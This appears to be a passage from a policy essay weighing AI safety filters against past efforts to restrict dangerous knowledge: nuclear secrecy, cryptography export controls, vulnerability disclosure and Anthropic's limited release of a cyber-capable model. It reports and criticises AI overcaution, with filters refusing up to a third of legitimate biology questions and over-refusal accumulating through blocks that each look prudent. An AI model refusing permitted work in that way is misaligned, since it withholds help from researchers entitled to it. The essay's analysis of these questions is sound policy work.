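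Evidence from outside a request can help in judging it. Wybitul proposes a form of managed access for sensitive answers, and estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. AI Snake Oil argues that judging a whole account, with perhaps hundreds of questions, is much easier than judging each question separately. OpenAI expects that anyone trying to cause serious biological harm would have to use its models for weeks or months, which would give reviewers time to notice.

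### An illustration with a million questions

When hostile questions are rare, even a very accurate filter flags mostly legitimate ones. In a hypothetical example, a model receives a million biology questions, of which 10 are hostile. The filter catches 99% of the hostile questions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It therefore catches about 10 hostile questions and blocks about 5,000 legitimate ones, so only about one in 500 flagged questions is hostile.

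If h is the share of questions that are hostile, c the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of legitimate questions that it wrongly flags, then the hostile share of flagged questions is

ch / (ch + f(1 − h))

The table shows the effects of different improvements. The number of hostile questions missed is an average, so 0.1 means one miss in every ten million questions.

| Hostile questions caught | Legitimate questions wrongly flagged | Hostile questions missed per million | Legitimate questions blocked per million | Hostile share of flagged questions |
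|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.1 | 5,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 0.01 | 5,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 99% | 0.05% | 0.1 | 500 | 1 in 50 |
| 99% | 0.005% | 0.1 | 50 | 1 in 6 |
| 99% | 0.001% | 0.1 | 10 | 1 in 2 |

Catching 99.9% of hostile questions instead of 99% prevents nine out of ten misses but doesn't help the 5,000 people whose legitimate questions are flagged. Cutting false alarms by a factor of ten spares 4,500 of them and makes human review more practical. At five minutes a question, staff would need about 420 hours to review everything flagged in the top row, about 40 hours at a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, and 5 hours at 0.005%. For half the flagged questions to be hostile, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 0.001%, which is roughly the share of all questions that are hostile.

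Anthropic's 0.05% rate covers all harmless traffic, most of which has nothing to do with pathogens. Rates on biology can be far higher. In one test, Mahato found that two models refused about a third of the legitimate questions, while two others refused none.

False alarms also add up for anyone who asks a lot of questions. At a rate of 0.5%, a researcher who asks 200 has a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block, if the errors are independent. Account review should help. If the developer investigates only accounts with five or more flags, the researcher's chance of being investigated is about 0.4%, while someone who asked all ten hostile questions would almost certainly be investigated. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. A virologist asks about viruses all year, and a filter that is wrong about one of those questions will probably be wrong about many. Without some check on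 who holds each account, most of the people investigated could be virologists.

### What delay can buy

A filter on a closed model, however accurate, protects only until an unguarded model reaches the same capability. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight ones.

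The number of developers makes it hard to keep safeguards on every model. Bernardi and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million, and that two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing than GPT-3. Some developers will release models without safeguards, if only because safeguards can make a product worse, and some countries will allow it.

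A filter is therefore sufficient only if other defences are ready when the unguarded model arrives. Toner would use the interval before then, which she calls the "adaptation buffer", to build them. She thinks holding back new capabilities for a while or forecasting them earlier could lengthen it. Forecasting may add more time. If testers could foresee a dangerous capability a year before any model had it, and unguarded models followed four months after the first guarded one, society would have 16 months to prepare, 12 of them from the forecast. In April 2025, Toner thought the interval had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

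A developer can use such an interval to help defenders, as Anthropic did in software. In April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from general release, so that they could search their own code for flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. Finding the flaws early gives the code's owners a chance to fix them before attackers get a similar model.

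One objection is that some harms have no quick remedy. A vaccine may take years or never arrive, so extra months help much less than they do in software. Toner accepts that the interval may be too short, or the adaptations too hard, to prevent enormous damage. Someone might also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation more dangerous, which would end the interval without warning.

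In biology, the objection is weaker than it looks, because defences include more than cures. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish measures that make misuse harder, measures that stop it from causing harm, and measures that limit the damage afterwards. Stocks of protective equipment and better disease monitoring help against many pathogens, including ones nobody has predicted. Postponing an attack also has value, even if nothing else improves in the meantime.

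But a strict filter often blocks questions from the scientists who would build the biological defences. A developer who blocks too much can therefore waste some of the time the filter gains, unless those scientists have another way to get access.

If there is no adequate defence against a weapon, as Shevlane and Dafoe say of nuclear bombs, a restriction on knowledge has to hold for as long as the weapon is dangerous, not just until a defence is developed.

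## Nuclear weapons: the record of government secrecy

Since the 1940s, the United States has tried to restrict nuclear knowledge indefinitely, with penalties up to death. Nuclear weapons have spread to fewer countries than many people feared, but the historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that this shows secrecy succeeded. His book *Restricted Data* covers the American system from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, to the years after the Cold War. It concludes that the value of secrets "appears overblown", but Wellerstein writes that he still doesn't know whether nuclear secrecy works at all. Both statements appear in Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023), *Roundtable Review 15-11*, a set of scholars' reviews of the book with a reply from Wellerstein.

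### Physicists censor themselves, 1939 to 1940

Physicists were the first to restrict nuclear knowledge, and no government asked them to. Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 history based on the participants' papers and interviews, begins with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had worried about nuclear explosives since the early 1930s. When Szilard heard in January 1939 that other scientists had split the uranium atom, he urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, to keep further work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that in February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris with a similar proposal, under which physicists in England, France and America would discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if a chain reaction looked possible.

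Under the plan that followed, physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in four countries would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Fermi reluctantly accepted a majority decision to delay his group's paper. Two leading British physicists and a group in Washington promised their support.

Joliot's group refused to join the pact. They disliked secrecy in principle, and they feared losing credit for their discoveries and the funding that came with it. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group had proposed the pact, so they doubted that everyone would keep to it. They also expected copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. A mistaken press report suggested that Americans had already published the same result, so the secret seemed to be out.

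The French published in April 1939. Their paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and it may have done the same in the Soviet Union. One laboratory's refusal had defeated an agreement among the others. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official history of the bomb project, publication then continued freely for about another year.

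A second attempt worked better. In June 1940, as France was collapsing, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. The committee let harmless papers through and withheld the rest, and within a few weeks it controlled all American publication on fission without any government involvement. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit, which addressed the worry about losing credit.

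In the spring of 1940 Fermi, again under protest, withheld a measurement that was important for building reactors. German scientists later made their own measurement, got it wrong and committed themselves to a scarce material they never had enough of. Weart writes that the war might conceivably have gone differently if Fermi had published. This is perhaps the best evidence in the nuclear record that withholding a single fact can lead a rival to a wrong decision. The effect also depended on luck, because a more careful German experiment would have produced the correct result.

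### The Smyth Report and the Atomic Energy Act

The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the biggest secret, that an atomic bomb was possible. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released the Smyth Report, a history of the bomb project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Smyth wrote in his preface that responsibility for national policy rests on citizens, according to *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012), a post on Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data. The army had a different motive. Officials thought that releasing selected information would make the rest easier to keep secret, according to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a US Department of Energy account.

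General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, withheld the details but released the broad outline, including which general approaches had worked, because he expected people to learn it from the newspapers. Some critics thought the outline was the more important secret to keep, since a country that knew which approaches worked would find the details for itself. The same objection applies to a model that gives a general explanation and withholds the specifics, as OpenAI trains its models to do.

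Soviet publishers soon brought out a Russian translation, and Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn read it in a labour camp and gave a talk on it to fellow prisoners. Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data, also notes that the report's second edition left out a sentence from the first about a production problem, but the Russian edition included it. An American physicist who compared the versions in 1948 concluded that Soviet readers had studied the report closely. Wellerstein takes the episode as an example of how hiding something can draw attention to it.

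The engineering details stayed secret for longer. But as two reviewers in the roundtable point out, the report's focus on physics, which was less sensitive, encouraged the public to believe in a single "secret" of the bomb.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave nuclear secrecy a very broad legal basis by creating a category called Restricted Data. The category covers all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material they need and using that material to generate power, unless the government has released the data. Such information is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, explained that under this theory the government need not show that it had ever classified the information, or that anyone had leaked or stolen it. Congress toughened the bill after the discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. The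 maximum penalty for misuse or espionage became death or life imprisonment, according to *Liminal 1946* (2013), on Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data.

The category has lasted for 80 years, though the government has released much of what it once covered. In the 1950s the United States wanted to promote nuclear power, so it declassified many studies for two international conferences in Geneva. The published proceedings of the conferences ran to 49 volumes.

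In an interview with D’Agostino (2021) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Wellerstein said that much of what remains secret is dull, but that there is a respectable argument for withholding almost any single item. Releasing one technical fact brings a modest benefit at best and at worst helps a terrorist or a hostile state build a bomb, so an official can always justify waiting. Wellerstein thinks the secrecy resulting from thousands of such decisions kept most Americans from knowing how large their country's arsenal had become, and left a very small number of people to make decisions affecting hundreds of millions. Over-refusal by an AI model can build up in the same way, through blocks that each look prudent.

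### What the spies were worth

Groves later admitted to Congress that his censors had been better at keeping secrets from the press, allies and legislators than at catching spies. The best-known spy was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team who worked on the bomb and passed information to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, ending the American monopoly after four years.

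Estimates of how much time Fuchs saved the Soviet Union are close, even though they come from both American and Soviet sources. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, put it at one to two years, according to *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a newspaper report from November 1950. Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017) reports that Georgy Flerov, a physicist in the Soviet project, said the spies had saved perhaps one or two years at most, though he had every reason to play down their part. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years. Sam Lebovic and Kaeten Mistry, the two reviewers who commented on the Smyth Report's physics, say that espionage sped up the Soviet bomb only a little, if at all.

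The saving was modest partly because Soviet scientists did not simply follow a blueprint. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that they used Fuchs's data to coordinate their investigations, to check their own results and as a goal. The scientists acknowledged that the intelligence had kept them off false trails, but said it left them many questions to solve. Even where they had full American details, they had to test their own materials, because Soviet glues and solder differed from American ones.

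If the spies saved the Soviet Union one or two years, perfect secrecy might have extended the American monopoly from four years to five or six. The value of the extra time would have depended on how governments used it. In June 1946 the United States presented a plan for international control of atomic energy to a United Nations commission, but no such system followed. Eglė Rindzevičiūtė, who introduces the roundtable, thinks the Soviet Union was very unlikely to have supported one so early. Lebovic and Mistry are less ready to rule out Soviet support. They also argue that the attempt to keep the bomb secret helped to worsen relations between the two countries, which would mean that secrecy damaged the diplomacy it was supposed to allow time for.

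### What outsiders could work out

In 1964 Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a country with limited resources could design a credible nuclear weapon from unclassified sources alone. It gave the task to two young physicists with recent doctorates, and a third joined later. The laboratory ranked them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. After about three years of work, the laboratory concluded that such a country could do it, according to declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2025). The experiment tested only design, and the National Security Archive notes that access to fissile material (plutonium or enriched uranium) remains the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

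In 1979 the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine, from publishing what the journalist Howard Morland had pieced together about how hydrogen bombs work. It did so after the magazine sent the Department of Energy a copy of his article to check. Morland said that all his information was already public. The government argued that much of it was not, and that even public facts could become secret once somebody had put them together.

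In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Warren (1979) argued for delay. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, since it takes a large, sophisticated industry and a group of talented scientists, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid some dead ends. He reasoned that the knowledge could not be as easy to obtain as the magazine claimed, because only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first American one. Other countries might well build one eventually, but he thought that time could be critical with weapons of mass destruction. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe press freedom, but a later court could correct that error. If wrongly allowing it contributed to a nuclear war, nobody could reverse the result. On 26 March he barred publication of the disputed passages.

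The restriction lasted about six months. Physicists at the government's Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator citing published sources that revealed the same idea. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. Then Charles Hansen, a private citizen, set out the idea in a letter to another senator. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed Hansen's letter, and the Justice Department gave up the next day, as The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported. *The Progressive* published the article in November.

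The appeals court dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) without ruling on whether information can be secret from birth, so the legal theory survived the case. Warren's fear is difficult to check, because a country that had learned something useful from the article would have had little reason to announce it.

By suing, the government had also signalled that Morland's account was worth suppressing, even though it contained errors. Nor could the government say reliably what was still secret, and shortly before the case ended, a Justice Department lawyer admitted that "nobody could know, what was out there". The Federation of American Scientists' *Twenty Years After* (1999) describes a similar confusion later, when a former weapons designer accused a congressional committee of publishing a classified warhead design, unaware that a news magazine had printed the same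 drawing four years earlier.

Anyone who filters nuclear questions faces this problem, including Anthropic, which built a nuclear classifier with a US agency. Officials with access to the secrets are an obvious source of advice, but Wellerstein warns that few of them have experience finding out what is already public.

### The A. Q. Khan network

A leak about how to make fissile material was probably more damaging than Morland's article, which was about weapon design. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took plans for uranium enrichment from his employer, a Dutch contractor to the British, Dutch and German enrichment company URENCO. American officials had tried to get allies, including the Netherlands, to adopt US secrecy rules, but their efforts did not stop a single insider from taking the plans.

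Khan used the plans in Pakistan's programme and later built a network that sold equipment and designs on the black market until governments exposed it in 2003 and 2004. Jonathan Hunt, another reviewer in the roundtable, lists Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea as its customers. All four had weapons programmes, but only Pakistan and North Korea built weapons. Pakistan first tested one in 1998, more than twenty years after the theft. Libya agreed to give up its programme in 2003, after talks with the United States and Britain.

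The four countries had access to the same supplier but got very different results, so the plans cannot have been the deciding factor. The leak still did harm, because a country that can enrich its own uranium no longer needs a foreign supplier, who might refuse to sell or insist on inspections.

### Skill that documents leave out

Even good plans leave out much of what their users need. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to developing nuclear weapons. They contrast it with explicit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of explicit knowledge as knowledge that people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store and copy without meeting. MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence is the history of how the weapons developed and spread, and designers'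 recollections.

The Manhattan Project's physicists at first expected that producing the fissile material would be difficult and that turning it into a bomb would be easy by comparison. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, because the work there would be too simple. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them doing engineering that the physicists had underestimated.

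They conclude that tacit knowledge, because it passes between people, can die with them. If all design work stopped and no new generation learned the craft, nuclear weapons would in an important, though qualified, sense have been "uninvented". The documents might survive, but a country that wanted the weapons again would have to do something closer to reinventing them than copying them.

The Nth Country Experiment counts against this argument without refuting it. Newcomers produced a credible design from published sources in three years, but they never had to build the weapon. Reinventing the bomb should also be easier than inventing it, because the scientists at Los Alamos did not know whether a bomb would work, and anyone trying now would know that it does.

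It is also unclear how the skills would disappear while any state still wanted them. American laboratories have not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, and they use experiments and computer simulations partly to maintain their expertise. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament hard to reverse. A country would also have to dismantle the materials and institutions behind its weapons, and change how people think about them.

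Tacit knowledge may therefore slow a newcomer down without offering much hope of permanent forgetting.

### Why so few countries have the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today. Some countries without nuclear weapons, such as Germany and Japan, have had the scientists and industry to build them for decades and have chosen not to. Both belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and rely on an alliance with the United States for their security. For countries like these, treaties and alliances explain the decision not to build nuclear weapons far better than secrecy does.

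For countries that do want the bomb, material and cost seem to matter most. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some of what a willing country needs: fissile material, scientists and specialists, processing plants, computing power, money, a place to test and institutions that can manage a very large construction project. A leaked document supplies none of these. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that whether a country had the written information doesn't usually explain its success or failure in getting the bomb. He attributes the failures to politics, expense, treaties, allies, enemies and sabotage.

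Secrecy still deserves some of the credit. The best argument for it is that it adds cost and delay, which gives diplomacy more time. Wellerstein considers this reasonable but hard to prove. The estimates for Fuchs suggest that secrecy could delay a large state with excellent physicists by a year or two. It might have delayed a weaker country for longer, but when a country never got close to a bomb, there is little evidence of which obstacle stopped it.

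Secrecy and control of materials also overlap, because restricting enrichment technology helps keep fissile material scarce. This is why Khan's theft mattered so much. The nuclear record supports guarding knowledge of how to get past a physical bottleneck more than it supports guarding everything connected with a weapon.

That lesson is much less useful for a computer virus, whose written code, as Wellerstein points out, is already the finished technology.

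## Cryptography and software flaws: the record in computing

Like a computer virus, an encryption program works for anyone who has the code. The US government still spent about 25 years trying to restrict encryption, first by controlling what academics published and then what companies exported, and it mostly failed. In the same period, people who found security flaws in software settled on keeping them secret for only a few months before publishing them, which has worked much better.

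### Cryptography: from academic papers to exports

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious research on codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University showed in *New Directions in Cryptography* how two people who had never met could agree on a secret key over an open line. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, a practical system for encrypting and signing messages. The new research worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones.

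In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, that publishing cryptography research could break the law. American arms regulations counted encryption as a munition and covered technical information as well as equipment. For a while MIT stopped mailing the RSA paper to the thousands of magazine readers who had asked for it. In 1978 the government put secrecy orders on two patent applications, one of them from a university professor, but lifted both within months after protests. Justice Department lawyers advised the same year that it was unconstitutional to make private scientists get a licence before publishing ideas about cryptography.

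The NSA then tried persuasion. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a study group, which recommended in 1981 that researchers send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes but not insist on them. The scheme resembled the physicists' committee of 1940, except that the physicists had agreed their work was dangerous, while many cryptographers thought theirs made people safer. It also could work only if everyone who held a copy of a paper kept it private. In 1989 Xerox withheld a paper by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle, after the NSA objected. But copies had already gone to outside readers, and the programmer John Gilmore posted one on the internet.

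Even complete secrecy had not stopped others from finding the central ideas. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, had worked out the essentials of both American discoveries by 1974, and Britain kept this secret until 1997. The academics made the same discoveries independently only two to four years after GCHQ.

Export controls on products lasted longer. For much of the 1990s, American companies could easily export encryption software only if it used short keys, typically of 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try, so a 40-bit key has about a trillion possibilities and a 128-bit key has about 300 trillion trillion times as many. Netscape offered a web browser with strong encryption in the United States and a version with weak encryption abroad. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message protected by the weak version in eight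 days, using computers he had access to at work. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that broke a message encrypted with the US government's 56-bit standard in under three days.

The rules also produced some strange distinctions. In 1994 the State Department ruled that Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* could be exported without a licence, but that a disk containing code printed in the book needed one. Prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann, who had written the free encryption program PGP, for about three years because copies had gone abroad. They dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

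Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the system in court in 1995. He had written a short program that turned a hash function, a kind of mathematical scrambler that anyone could export, into an encryption system, and the State Department had told him he needed a licence to publish it. A federal judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on it. An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. The full court then withdrew that opinion to hear the case again, but the government relaxed its rules first, and the case ended in 2003 without a final ruling. Bernstein's victory therefore set less legal precedent than people often suppose, although another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

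In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export mass-market encryption of any strength to most countries after a single review. Anyone could post publicly available source code online after notifying the government. Both the courts and the market had added pressure for the change. A 1999 survey led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong methods. American companies were losing sales to firms the controls could not reach. A growing part of the economy, including banks and online shops, also depended on strong encryption.

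What the delay achieved is hard to measure because any intelligence it preserved is secret. The controls probably kept encryption weak in popular products for most of a decade, which must have made some messages easier to read. In 1996 a National Research Council committee recommended gradually relaxing the controls but not abolishing them, so it evidently thought they still had some value. It also found that they had reduced the supply of strong encryption within the United States, since many companies did not want to make two versions. Some of the damage outlasted the policy. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still supported the old export-grade encryption, which attackers could exploit.

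The history of controls on cryptography is strong evidence that a government cannot contain useful software that foreigners can write and customers want to buy. It is weaker evidence that containment is a bad aim, because encryption is mainly a defensive tool, and the controls withheld protection from ordinary users in order to keep it from a few dangerous ones. The balance of uses is different for a program that breaks into other people's computers.

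### How researchers came to disclose flaws

After a worm spread across the early internet in 1988, the US government funded a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, CERT, to coordinate responses to such incidents. People who found flaws in software could report them to CERT, which told the maker and usually kept the details private until a repair was ready. Many researchers complained that companies ignored flaws that nobody else knew about. From 1993, some of them published the full details immediately on a mailing list called Bugtraq. This approach, known as full disclosure, embarrassed companies into acting and let users protect themselves, but it also gave attackers the details on the same day.

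The compromise, now called coordinated disclosure, is to warn the maker privately and set a date for publishing the flaw, because the deadline makes the maker act. CERT adopted a 45-day limit in 2000, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in everybody's software, chose 90 days in 2014. Researchers now usually disclose a flaw 90 days after discovering it. If a patch comes sooner, they usually wait about 45 days after its release so that users have time to install it.

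There is fairly good evidence that disclosure deadlines speed up repair. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan and colleagues found that once a flaw became public, the software's vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

The effect on attacks is more mixed. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang used data from decoy computers and found that announcing a patch for a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks, which then faded, whereas patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș used records from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. By then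 the attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days, against victims who had no defence. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times, and everyone who was slow to update was exposed.

Defenders can still have the advantage, because one patch can protect millions of users. They gain most if software has a limited stock of flaws, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found some evidence of such a limit in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take unusual care over security, and found that people reported flaws in its original code less often over seven and a half years. Eric Rescorla had earlier analysed a wider range of software and found no clear decline.

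A defender risks little by keeping a flaw secret if attackers are unlikely to find it themselves. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of more than 200 secret flaws and their exploits. They estimated that outsiders would discover and disclose about 6% of such a collection in a year. Other researchers that year put the figure at 15 to 20%. Both estimates come from a time when people did most of the searching.

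### Anthropic gives defenders a head start

In April 2026 Anthropic applied the principle of coordinated disclosure to a whole model. *Project Glasswing* (2026) described Claude Mythos Preview as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, and another in a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

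The partners soon found flaws by the thousand, but repairs came much more slowly. For open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave figures for each stage:

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
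| Real and serious among those checked | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some unchecked | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic expected more patches to follow, since most of the reports were recent. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. Businesses did better with their own code, where they did not have to wait for a volunteer, and used a less capable public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

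The gap was still wide around September, when Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public records for *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). He counted 26,153 findings of all severities, of which only about a tenth had reached a maintainer. The records listed 202 as fixed, though Anthropic's own dashboard gave 421. Among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity, whose company sells information about software flaws, still considers AI very valuable for finding them. Schneier, who wrote *Applied Cryptography*, was more critical in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He denied that Mythos found flaws better than other models did, and objected that the company was asking people to trust results it would not release in detail. Anthropic's reason is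 that publishing details before a patch would put users at risk, which is also the reason for coordinated disclosure, but in the meantime outsiders cannot fully check its claims.

### What the restriction withheld

The best independent assessment supports part of Anthropic's claim and part of Schneier's. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, separated finding a flaw from building an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit-building, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, also reported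 a clear advance, with the biggest improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also brought a surge in spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked code for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview reported five problems in curl, but only one was a real security flaw, and it was minor. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in this work was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered.

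This makes the restriction look better targeted than it might have been, because an attacker needs a working exploit, whereas a defender can often repair a flaw without one. But exploits also help defenders, because the model confirms that a flaw is real by building one, which saves them a great deal of checking.

The restriction also lasted only nine weeks, less than the 90 days the software industry normally allows for fixing one flaw. In its May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model. Eighteen days later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with filters on cybersecurity requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had changed its position. The defenders' head start now depends on how long Fable 5's filters hold and when another developer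 releases an equally capable model without filters.

### Patching under strain

The repair of two serious flaws in PHP in October 2026 showed how much pressure AI had put on coordinated disclosure. PHP is a programming language that, by some estimates, runs more than 70% of websites. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that a security audit had pointed to one of the flaws in 2024, but the small team responsible could not agree on a fix that would not break other software. On 11 August 2026, after AI tools had helped to examine the code, a researcher reported both flaws with their full consequences. The team then made repair its top priority and released the patch 71 days after the report. This fits the older evidence that outside pressure speeds up repair.

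In the last two days, rumours spread on social media, the firm that had reported the flaws published a revealing video by mistake, and a distributor released the repaired software before everyone else had it. An attacker can study a repair to learn what it fixes, so the early release revealed part of the secret. OpenAI and two security companies had found the same flaws in their own audits. Garfinkel and Dafoe had suggested that automation might make searchers' discoveries overlap more. If it does, the low rediscovery rates of 2017 are out of date, and a defender who keeps a flaw secret takes a bigger risk.

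*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 had passed 100,000 by 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. Microsoft had fixed a record 622 in one monthly update, and Bank of America had brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws Mythos had found. That month a string of outages hit large organisations, which Hendrix and Faler took as a sign that the rush to patch was itself causing failures.

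The evidence for that is strong in only one case. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some NSA systems had failed to restart after patching that followed the PHP alert (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI had not caused its outage. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. The government saw no sign that the outages were connected. Even so, the NSA's trouble shows why a careful organisation might test a patch before installing it, although its systems remain exposed during the testing.

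### Defenders first, and those who patch late

Policy researchers call the idea behind Project Glasswing differential access, a term that *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also uses for the programme. Locking a powerful model away deprives defenders of it too, while determined attackers may build or steal something similar. Supporters would instead tighten access as the danger rises, so that everyone could use mildly risky tools, checked professionals could use stronger ones, and only a few trusted organisations could use the most dangerous. Those whose work protects others would get priority, because one repair in a shared piece of code helps everybody who runs it. Organisations too small to use such a model safely could have an approved specialist test their systems. In October Anthropic moved towards this arrangement by replacing its single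 list of partners with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

The most serious objection is that a head start in finding flaws does little for organisations that install patches late or never. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone call these "trailing-edge organizations". They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Murphy and Stone think many such firms have escaped so far because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. That protection is disappearing because AI makes it easier to carry out additional attacks. Releasing a large number of patches may even make things worse for these firms at first, since attackers can use each patch to work out where to look for flaws.

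Of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 used versions too old to receive patches. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never be repaired.

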